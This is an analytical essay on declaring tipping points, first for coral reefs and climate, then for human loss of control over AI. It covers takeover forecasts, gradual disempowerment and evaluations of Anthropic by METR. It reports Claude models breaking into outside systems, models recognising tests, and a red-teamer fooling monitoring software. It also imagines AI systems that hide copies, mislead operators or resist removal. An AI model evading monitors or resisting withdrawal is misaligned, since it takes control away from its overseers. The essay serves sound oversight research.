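Within three weeks of the October 2025 headlines, Emily Darling of the Wildlife Conservation Society and Melissa Wright of Bloomberg Philanthropies responded in *Vive la resilient* (2025). They accept that reefs have lost a great deal of coral, but warn that calling the loss inevitable invites resignation, because people who hear that "the story is already over" give up on influencing how it ends.

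Darling and Wright point to reefs that recovered. In Fiji, reefs that had lost more than half of their hard coral returned almost to their pre-cyclone levels within four years. In the Seychelles, reefs recovered faster from the 2016 heatwave than from the one in 1998. These cases show that some reefs can still recover, which the declaration doesn't deny, but a few selected successes are weak evidence about reefs in general. Darling and Wright also expect future reefs to be smaller, flatter and slower-growing, and describe this as "change, not collapse". Others might cite the same changes as evidence that reefs have tipped.

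One can accept the declaration and still share the worry. The Stockholm Resilience Centre announced that the first climate tipping point had been reached, and later warned that the news may lead governments and funders to believe it is too late. Its *Protecting coral reefs with hopeful visions* presents a study, co-written by Darling, that is meant to counter this belief with three stories about how reefs might fare. One of them, "Project Reefoir", assumes that some tipping points are unavoidable and describes what communities could still do, such as protecting cooler refuges, breeding corals and finding other sources of income.

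The report's advice on governance gives the critics some support. Its section *Governance of Earth system tipping points* (Milkoreit and Willcock, 2025) divides tipping into three phases. Before tipping, governments should concentrate on prevention. During the "reorganisation" that follows, they should manage the impacts, and in the last phase they should help societies live with the new state. The section calls prevention "only meaningful in the pre-tipping phase". A funder who took this literally and believed that reefs had tipped would stop paying to prevent their loss, which is the opposite of what the coral chapter recommends.

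The same section says that reefs "might be in the reorganization phase in 2030". This is much more tentative than the report's key messages, which say that reefs are already crossing the tipping point. Together, the passages suggest that there was still time for prevention in 2025.

Neither Darling and Wright nor the Stockholm Resilience Centre offers evidence that any funder has pulled out. The participants' recommendations also hardly differ. Vogt-Vincent, who rejects the declaration, calls for net-zero emissions as soon as possible, limits on fishing gear and less wastewater, and the report recommends almost the same measures.

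### Why some scientists would rather not wait

Lenton and six colleagues argued for speaking early in a 2019 *Nature* commentary, which Green Christian's *Climate tipping points* (2022) reprinted. "To err on the side of danger is not a responsible option," they wrote. The 2025 report similarly argues that by the time scientists are certain a system has crossed its tipping point, it will be too late to prevent the crossing, so the only credible strategy is to act in advance. Milkoreit and Willcock add that not knowing where a threshold lies strengthens the case for precaution, because the harm could be severe and irreversible.

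This is a good argument for cutting emissions before anyone knows where the thresholds are, but a weaker one for declaring that a system has already crossed its threshold. If people have to act in advance, they need a warning before the crossing. A declaration can still help people prepare for the consequences, or reverse the warming during a grace period, but only if it is roughly right.

### The odds at which to speak

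How sure should scientists be before they speak? It depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the system has crossed its threshold, M the cost of staying silent about a real crossing, and F the cost of a false alarm. On average, silence costs p × M and declaring costs (1 − p) × F. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the probability required to declare a crossing is 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%.

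By this rule, scientists should have declared more tipping points crossed than they did. The rough estimates earlier in this account put the chance that warming has passed the threshold at 16% for West Antarctica, 23% for Greenland and, even on the older, higher range, 32% for reefs. All three are well above 5%. But if scientists declared all three crossed, on average only 0.71 of the declarations would be true (0.16 + 0.23 + 0.32) and more than two would be false.

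The rule shows when an alarm is worth raising, not whether the threshold has been crossed. A doctor may order a biopsy when the chance of cancer is 5%, because missing a tumour is much worse than an unnecessary test, but should not tell the patient that she has cancer. Similarly, a 5% chance is enough to justify saying, truthfully, that an ice sheet may have passed its threshold and that coastal cities should plan for that. Declaring that the threshold has been crossed would be wrong in about 95% of such cases.

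False alarms may also become more harmful as they accumulate. If lost trust made each one five times as harmful, while the harm from a missed crossing stayed the same, the required probability would rise to 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, and West Antarctica would no longer qualify.

The figure of 20 is doubtful because M should include only the harm that a declaration would prevent. Kopp and colleagues propose a useful test, which is to ask what people and institutions would do differently if they learned that a crossing was imminent. For most systems, they find little beyond faster emissions cuts, which are needed anyway, and emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight. Some coastal planners already allow for the collapse of an ice sheet without waiting for a declaration. Where a declaration would change nothing, staying silent does no harm, so declaring isn't worth the risk of even a mildly harmful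 false alarm.

For reefs, a false declaration could do more harm than a missed one. If Darling and Wright are right, wrongly stating that reefs are past saving could lead people to abandon reefs that would have survived. Suppose this mistake is 20 times as harmful as failing to announce a real crossing. Scientists should then be at least 20/21, or 95%, sure before they declare one. The same rough method gave 93% for the 2025 threshold range. The evidence is therefore easily strong enough for an urgent warning, but whether it is strong enough for a declaration depends on how the audience will react, which nobody has measured.

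### Who makes the declaration

A team from 87 institutions made the coral declaration, according to the University of Potsdam's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025 released ahead of COP30* (2025). A group of that size is less likely than a single laboratory to rely entirely on one unusual method, but it was also trying to change policy. In the summary, the team demands "unprecedented action" from leaders at the COP30 summit, whose incoming president wrote the foreword, and recommends banning future sales of petrol cars and gas boilers in key markets. One of the editors works for the conservation charity WWF-UK. More than 200 delegates to that year's Global Tipping Points conference endorsed its statement, which contained similar demands.

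The report carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own, not those of their employers or funders. Having a cause does not make the authors wrong, and their critics have causes too, since Darling and Wright both work for organisations that support reef conservation. But the same project chose the threshold estimate, judged that warming had passed it and wrote the appeal to governments, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the hope of influencing COP30 affected the choice between "are crossing" and "may be crossing".

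A single research paper usually makes a narrower claim and shows its method, so other scientists can challenge it, as they did with the 2023 prediction of when the Atlantic circulation would collapse. But a paper gives the result of one approach, and newspapers usually report it before other scientists reply. Press conferences and press releases are the least reliable, because the strongest wording can appear there without peer review. The phrase "point of no return" became attached to West Antarctica this way in 2014.

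The IPCC works more slowly and states its uncertainty on fixed scales. Terms such as "likely" give probabilities, while confidence levels, from low to high, describe how good the evidence is. *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points* (Stocker, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IPCC assessed the Atlantic circulation. Most models agreed that the circulation would not collapse before 2100, but the IPCC had only medium confidence in this because the models lack some processes and may make the circulation too stable. It judged a collapse by 2300 under high emissions about as likely as not. These statements are less memorable than "we have crossed it", but they separate what the models show from how far to trust them.

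Fixed scales don't guarantee a correct answer, as the IPCC's high-confidence projection for reefs at 1.2°C showed. The process also takes time. Lenton and others published their list of tipping elements in 2008, but the term did not reach the IPCC's main summary for policymakers on climate science until 2021. The process moved faster for the global carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit for a given level of warming. Researchers first proposed it in about 2009, and by 2013 the IPCC could defend the idea against strong resistance from some policymakers.

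Stocker and colleagues want the IPCC to assess tipping points formally within a decade, together with IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. They describe the IPCC's past treatment of tipping points as "more nuanced, perhaps even conservative" and contrast it with "doomsday" coverage in the media. Lenton, the scientist most closely associated with early declarations, is a co-author, so he also supports this slower process. Early declarations and formal assessment are compatible if an author team warns that a system may have crossed its threshold as soon as the odds justify it, and leaves the claim that it *has* crossed to a body that must first reconcile dissenting views.

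Neither of them can settle what the public should do about it. When Lenton and his colleagues used a formula in 2019 to argue that the planet was in a state of emergency, the geographer Mike Hulme of Cambridge University objected, telling the BBC, as quoted by Science 2.0, that declaring an emergency takes political judgement and is a task for "legitimate political actors". On that view, scientists can supply the probability that a threshold has been crossed, but governments and voters should decide the relative harm of a missed crossing and a false alarm (the 20 in the calculation above).

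## What a point of no return would mean for human control over AI

In many simulations, the shutdown of the Atlantic circulation becomes inevitable 50 to 100 years before it happens. Some AI researchers expect a similar delay in the loss of human control over AI. In their view, the last chance to prevent that loss could pass while people still seem to be in charge.

### Dating the loss of influence

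Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave three examples:

- A company has built a superhuman AI but hasn't released it. Nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will soon deploy their own. The AIs may need years to take over, but nobody can stop them any more.
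- Weaker AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while their capabilities improve faster than safety methods.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

No AI governs anything in these examples, and in the last one AI isn't even very capable except at persuasion.

In a later post, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that economic growth would be a poor warning sign. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. As a historical precedent, he noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but the world economy did not really speed up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It also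 shows why a claim of "no return" must specify a time period. The Philippines and Indonesia eventually became independent, while the Indigenous peoples of the Americas never regained most of their land.

Kokotajlo's definition depends on who "we" are and what they can do. Researchers who can only publish warnings may lose their influence years before a government that can shut down data centres does. The definition also doesn't require a threshold. In the later post, Kokotajlo describes the point of no return as the loss of "most of our ability" to reduce the risk, and expects it to be an extended period. Influence could decline gradually, with no year standing out from the others. If people lost a fifth of their remaining influence every year, about half would be gone after three years (0.8³ = 0.51), so someone counting from 2026 would put the loss of half in 2029, and someone counting from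 2029 would put it in 2032.

A stricter definition is the time after which nobody can prevent a particular outcome. For AI, that outcome is usually disempowerment, meaning that humanity can no longer steer its own future because AI systems hold the effective power. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so permanent disempowerment would qualify even if everyone survived. Ord also made the comparison with climate change, in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes. He said that because the effects of warming are so delayed, people should focus on when they can still act instead of when the catastrophe happens.

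### Sudden and gradual routes

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, described two ways humans could lose control to AI. He doubted the familiar story of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In his first scenario, "going out with a whimper", AI gets better at achieving whatever people can measure, and society slowly drifts away from what people want. For instance, it is easier to train an AI to lower the number of reported crimes than to make people safer. In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. These systems become widespread and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

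In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had handed over to AI. He imagined 100 billion AI "employees" doing the world's work. People would have no other way of getting it done. The AIs, who would make up almost all of the world's workers, would oppose any attempt to take the work back and could stop it.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

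*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the slow route. In this account, no AI has to seek power, and each one can do what its operator asks.

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** People steer companies and governments deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and cooperation. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers alive to spread them.
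2. **AI removes the need.** Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't. Countries face the same pressure from rivals. The expectation of AI may be enough to start this, because people and employers stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace.
3. **Human influence weakens.** Workers can't strike effectively if AI can replace them, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people.
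4. **Losses spread between the economy, culture and the state.** AI-driven companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them to grow further. Attempts to fix one problem may worsen another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.
5. **People lose the ability to reverse it.** At first they may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could end in extinction.

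Prosperity would be a misleading sign of safety. In a simplified model the paper illustrates, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

The first two steps are easier to accept than the last three. Oil states are decent evidence that governments care less about citizens whose taxes they don't need, but Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, so the link is only a tendency. The claim that losses in one area will spread to the others is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues show that this could happen but don't estimate how strong the effect would be.

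"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests that the point of no return hasn't passed. It says nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, but it describes ways people can still intervene, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI revenue.

### Could owners, voters and governments keep control?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson argues that people would keep their economic power by owning capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earn wages, competition may push those wages down to subsistence level because AIs are easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever is left. People would also still decide which films, news and advice to pay for, which would limit how far culture could shift against their interests.

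Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital is enough to keep humans in control. They point to England's landed aristocracy, which was very wealthy when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs, so wealth may not protect its owners when technology changes quickly. But the landowners lost to other people, which makes the example weaker evidence that humanity as a whole could lose to AI. Property also needs a state to enforce it, so the argument that ownership would preserve human control depends on whether people can keep control of the state.

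Davidson thinks some people would keep power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AIs were truthful, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. He accepts that most other people could lose their influence. He guesses that a future in which *everyone* loses power to well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

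If this objection is right and a few dozen people hold power permanently, humanity will not have lost control to AI, but nearly all humans will have lost the ability to steer their future. A claim that "we" have passed a point of no return might therefore be true if "we" means voters but false if it means presidents.

People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still vote on laws but rely on AI to propose, write and interpret them. Similarly, the British government still acts in the king's name, though he decides very little. This history supports the claim that an office can outlast its power. It doesn't support the claim that the holder will give up that power without resisting, since Parliament executed one English king in 1649 and another fled in 1688.

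David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that ordinary competition could drive a race to the bottom even if everyone had an AI that served them perfectly. A company that hands decisions to AI may be acting in its owners' interests when its rivals are doing the same. Whether this defeats Davidson's argument depends on how hard it is for companies and countries to agree on limits. An agreement between a few leading AI companies looks feasible, but one that binds every business using their models would be much harder to reach.

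Davidson's other main objection is that a slow problem leaves time to respond. People would understand gradual disempowerment better once it had begun, and could use AI to help fix it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects on the economy would unfold over decades, as electricity's did, because organisations are slow to change how they work.

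But time helps only if people can still use it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would damage the institutions that normally correct mistakes, such as elections, independent media and protest. The benefit of time then depends on whether people's understanding grows faster than their ability to act on it shrinks, and neither side has measured how fast either is changing.

In some of the strongest criticism, Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They leave out the conflict that a real loss of power would probably provoke, such as political movements against AI, and so make the loss look smoother than it would be. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. For example, AI surveillance could stop protests before they grow, and countries that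 reject AI could fall behind. Jedlička shows that the outcome is less certain than their paper suggests, but not that resistance would succeed.

Davidson found the argument more convincing when he tried to improve it. In his version, hundreds of companies sell AIs that flatter their users, people adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and those who want honest warnings become a shrinking minority. This version depends on AIs failing to tell people the truth, but not on AIs seeking power.

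### Comparing AI with a climate tipping point

A sudden takeover could plausibly have a threshold, a level of AI capability above which people could no longer defeat systems that tried to seize power. That level would depend on how good human defences were and how many systems had access to weapons, money or computers, just as the warming needed to tip the Amazon depends on how much forest people have cleared. Chance would also matter, because two equally capable AIs might behave differently.

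Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment has a threshold. The legal scholar Joshua Krook, whose work Jedlička summarises, expects a tipping point at which humanity loses control of society to AI. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open research question.

Mutual reinforcement would create a threshold only if it were strong enough. Suppose, as an illustration, that each point of influence that people lose in the economy, culture or the state costs them a further c points in each of the other two. One lost point then causes 2c more, which cause (2c)² more, and so on. The total is

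1 + 2c + (2c)² + … = 1/(1 − 2c)

The total loss is 2 points if c is 0.25 and 5 points if c is 0.4. At 0.5 the sum has no limit, and the loss continues until no influence remains. Resistance lowers c. If it cancels a quarter of every further loss, a c of 0.5 falls to 0.375 and the total loss is 4 points. Kulveit and Jedlička disagree mainly about the size of c after resistance, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

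The main self-amplifying process in a sudden takeover would be AI that develops better AI. Jeong (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports on a September 2026 paper in which 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, say they expect AI to automate most complex AI research projects within two years, which could compress years of progress into months. At Anthropic, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with only human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August (Jeong, 2026). Even if AI capabilities grew this quickly, people would lose control only if the AIs also acted against human wishes and succeeded.

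An AI takeover could be abrupt by any standard. Disempowerment that is gradual might still end abruptly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Jedlička also summarises, describes AI-related harms that accumulate and weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

AI differs most from climate in what makes the change irreversible. Physical processes can keep an ice sheet from recovering, whereas AI systems that had taken power could resist attempts to remove them, copy themselves and learn from each attempt. If they remained more capable than people, people could stay disempowered indefinitely. After a gradual loss of control, reversal might be possible but unpopular. In a discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return*, one contributor quotes a definition of a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory turn AI off but no longer have the geopolitical will.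 The contributor objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence can't mark a point of no return.

That is right as long as people can still act if they change their minds. A country that has lost its human engineers, doctors and administrators may regain the will to switch off AI but depend on it too much to do so. One commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that AI that accepts human correction would solve the problem. It would keep more options open, but people would still have to choose to use them. As with reefs and ice sheets, a claim of irreversibility needs a period and a condition, for example that people could not regain control within 50 years even if most governments wanted to.

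### Statements that the point is near or passed

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to declaring that a threshold had been passed. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* states, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get out, so taken literally this is a claim of no return. But Altman was describing progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he explained that the least likely part of the work was already done. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, a claim people debated fiercely on social media. Neither Altman's explanation nor Fortune's interpretation is a claim that humans have lost control.

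Christiano made a much more specific claim in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Days later he gave more figures in an interview published in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

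| Event | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 1 year | his overall view | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover | 1 year | developers go at full speed | well over 10% |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | no slowdown | about 1 in 3 |
| Takeover | 3 years | development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |

The three-year figure is higher than the one-year figure would suggest. A steady risk of 10% a year adds up to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), while a coin flip, or 50%, over the same period would require about 21% a year. Christiano explains the difference by saying that the coin flip assumes maximum speed and that much of the risk comes after the first year.

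These are forecasts of a takeover, and its point of no return could come earlier. Christiano worries that thieves could steal a powerful AI or the methods for building it. Its developer then couldn't gain time by holding it back, as in Kokotajlo's first example. Christiano doesn't believe this has happened yet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop working on better algorithms "right now", which makes sense only if stopping would still help. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself.

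Other warnings from autumn 2026 are also about the future. Hinton also spoke at the Toronto lectures, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his message and Christiano's as "chilling" and the time left to make AI safe as "rapidly collapsing". *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. His claim is about what AI might be able to do, and companies could still meet its condition.

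In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The word "preview" implies that this loss has not happened yet, though each incident may have involved a real, temporary loss of control over particular systems. A week later, the same magazine published an article by Billy Perrigo under the headline *The AI Tipping Point*. Its subtitle refers to the AI industry's growing alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action, not to any threshold in the technology.

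In his 2020 post, Kokotajlo raised the possibility that a gradual loss of control had begun years earlier and was still going on. He offered no evidence for this and asked readers only to keep it in mind. Even if such a loss has begun, it may still be reversible.

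## How a loss of human control to AI could be declared

The statements by Altman, Christiano and Kokotajlo are personal judgements. To declare that people had lost control of AI, a body would need a procedure that others could check. Climate scientists have used or tried four such procedures: comparing a measurement with an estimated threshold, using a model to show that an outcome is committed, searching for statistical warning signs, and watching whether a damaged system recovers.

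Each has a counterpart for AI, but none could support a declaration yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, but she was giving her own views.

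### An indicator above a threshold

AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One threshold in the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerns AI that automates AI research. This could speed up progress so much that people lose track of it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already passed the early-warning threshold. This resembles exceedance in climate science, because a model can be above the threshold while people remain in control.

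AI progress is harder to measure than temperature. Anthropic's February 2026 decision about research automation rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

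The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may help attackers significantly but don't meet the new threshold. Lowering the coral estimate put reefs above their threshold without any change in the reefs, and this rewording may have put the models below theirs without any change in the models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects AI companies to change any threshold that a model crosses if the crossing seems harmless. Some changes may be justified, but a company that sets the threshold, tests its own models against it and faces the consequences of crossing it has an obvious motive to change it.

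A threshold for loss of control would need a different indicator, such as this report's own suggestion of the share of government decisions made by AI that no official could reverse in practice. This indicator could raise a false alarm if officials had handed over decisions but could still take them back with some effort. It could miss a real loss if officials kept the right to reverse decisions but no longer understood them well enough to use it. A larger problem is that experts have no basis for choosing a threshold range. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* notes that people in AI safety put the probability of an AI takeover anywhere from under 1% to over 99%.

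### A model of a committed outcome

To test whether the collapse of Thwaites Glacier was already committed, glaciologists held the climate constant in a model. An equivalent test for AI would hold AI capabilities constant in a model while companies and governments kept adopting AI. If people still lost control, the loss would be committed in the glaciologists' sense, though a change of policy might still prevent it. The test would be useful because halting AI development would not by itself halt adoption.

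Existing models cannot yet support a declaration that humans have lost control to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. To find out whether that outcome is committed, a modeller would also need to know how strong each link is and how fast it acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but offers the scale as conceptual shorthand that can't be used to measure agency in a real country.

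Rough estimates of the links would not be enough. In the earlier illustration, each point of influence people lost in one area led to a loss of c points in each of two others. If researchers knew only that c was between 0.2 and 0.6, an initial loss of one point might level off at a total of 1.7 points (1/(1 − 0.4)) or grow until people had no influence left.

Climate modellers can check their results against the past, which is how Reese's team could see that their simulated ice sheet was losing too little ice. No society has lost control to AI, so a model of that process can't be checked in the same way. A model that leaves out human resistance could lead to a false declaration, and one that leaves out cooperation between AI systems could fail to show a real loss of control.

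### Statistical warning signs

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects occur. It also warns that the losses may be too subtle to notice until people have ceded their authority.

Some data already exist. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were losing autonomy, for example by coming to hold inaccurate beliefs. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, and users seemed to follow these scripts word for word. Some users also treated the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time.

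The study leaves the cause of the rise uncertain. People may have become more dependent, or different people may have started sending feedback. The measure also concerns individuals, and someone who copies an AI's wording in a family argument can still vote or go on strike.

A closer counterpart to critical slowing down would be the time institutions take to correct AI's mistakes. If agencies needed a week to reverse a wrong decision in 2027 and three months in 2030, their control might be weakening, or they might just have more cases. Four years of monthly readings would also be too few to measure slow fluctuations well, according to the error formula given for the Atlantic circulation. And because companies often replace their models, the fluctuations might never settle around a stable state.

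### The withdrawal test

A more direct approach is to try to take back control and see whether it works. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a loss of control by its severity and its persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. The test below is this report's own proposal for measuring something like persistence, and the case is hypothetical.

A government orders the country's hospitals, banks and ministries to remove a widely used AI system within 90 days. Beforehand, observers measure how much work the system does there. They then record whether operators obey, how long the withdrawal takes, how much money it costs and what other harm it does, including delayed surgeries and unpaid benefits.

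Suppose the system's remaining work halves every 30 days. At the deadline it still does 12.5% of its earlier work, and it falls to 5% after about 130 days. The withdrawal costs 0.1% of the country's annual output. Two years later the government withdraws a similar system, whose work halves every 60 days. That system still does 35% of its earlier work at the deadline and falls to 5% after about 260 days. Its withdrawal costs 1% of annual output. Both withdrawals succeed, but the second takes twice as long and costs ten times as much. That trend would be more worrying than either result alone.

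If an order fails, the reason matters as much as the failure.

| What observers see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The system stops, and people or older software do its work | People control this system |
| The system stops, and a rival AI does its work | People control this product, but may still depend on AI |
| The government cancels the order because it costs too much | People made the decision, but dependence limited their choice |
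| A company refuses to obey | The government has lost control to a company |
| Operators try to obey, but AI systems hide copies or mislead them | People have lost control of this system, at least for now |

The second row shows the test's main weakness. If a ministry can replace one AI with another in a week, it will pass easily without showing that it could manage without AI. To test that, the government would have to ban replacements as well, perhaps in a few offices for a month. Such a drill would be much cheaper, but staff could prepare for it, and an AI system that intended to resist a permanent ban could obey during the drill. In the worst case, a government that depends on AI completely would never give the order, so the test might produce no result.

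*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a different objection by separating control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. A country might be unable to withdraw an AI system and still have the schools, laws and living standards that its people want. The withdrawal test would then exaggerate the loss. The test also couldn't show that the loss was permanent, because one failed order shows only that one government did not succeed in the time it had. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it.

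### A system that may notice the test

An AI model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, whereas corals don't when divers count them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) discussed the same problem and drew part of its confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence that a model doesn't misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a good opportunity, because a model that was would also go weeks without a major incident.

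Human testers can play the part of a model that tries to evade monitoring. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes a researcher who worked inside Anthropic for weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Software that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. This conclusion depends on models continuing to write their plans where monitors can read them.

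AI also helps produce the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The company first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Claude found no further case as serious.

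People could hardly have reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts themselves, since at a minute each that would take one person 77 years of full-time work. They could read a random sample, but a sample can't rule out rare events. If they read 3,000 transcripts and found nothing bad, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the total were bad. That would still allow about 9,200 bad transcripts, and a single one might be enough for a loss of control.

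AI has begun to advise the people who judge its risks. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and code, and asked whether the draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything important. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes, pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the section candid. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. This is better than silence, and people can check each criticism. The praise is harder to rely on, because a dishonest model could have written the same review to appear honest.

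### METR's judgement of Anthropic

The closest thing so far to a formal outside verdict is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The three METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

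They also described the limits of the review. It was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after seeing the company's comments. The verdict appeared on 20 October but concerned the models of 15 July, 97 days earlier. That delay hardly matters for an ice sheet, but AI companies can release new models in that time.

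Giving an outside evaluator more access did not make the evidence more public. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR access to its systems similar to an employee's. METR used extensive confidential data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk. But it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when outsiders would most want to see it.

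Cotra argues that evaluators such as METR should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Outsiders would then have to trust only that METR wasn't lying, and not also its judgement on difficult questions.

Others doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Similar ties to a client might require an accountant to refuse an audit.

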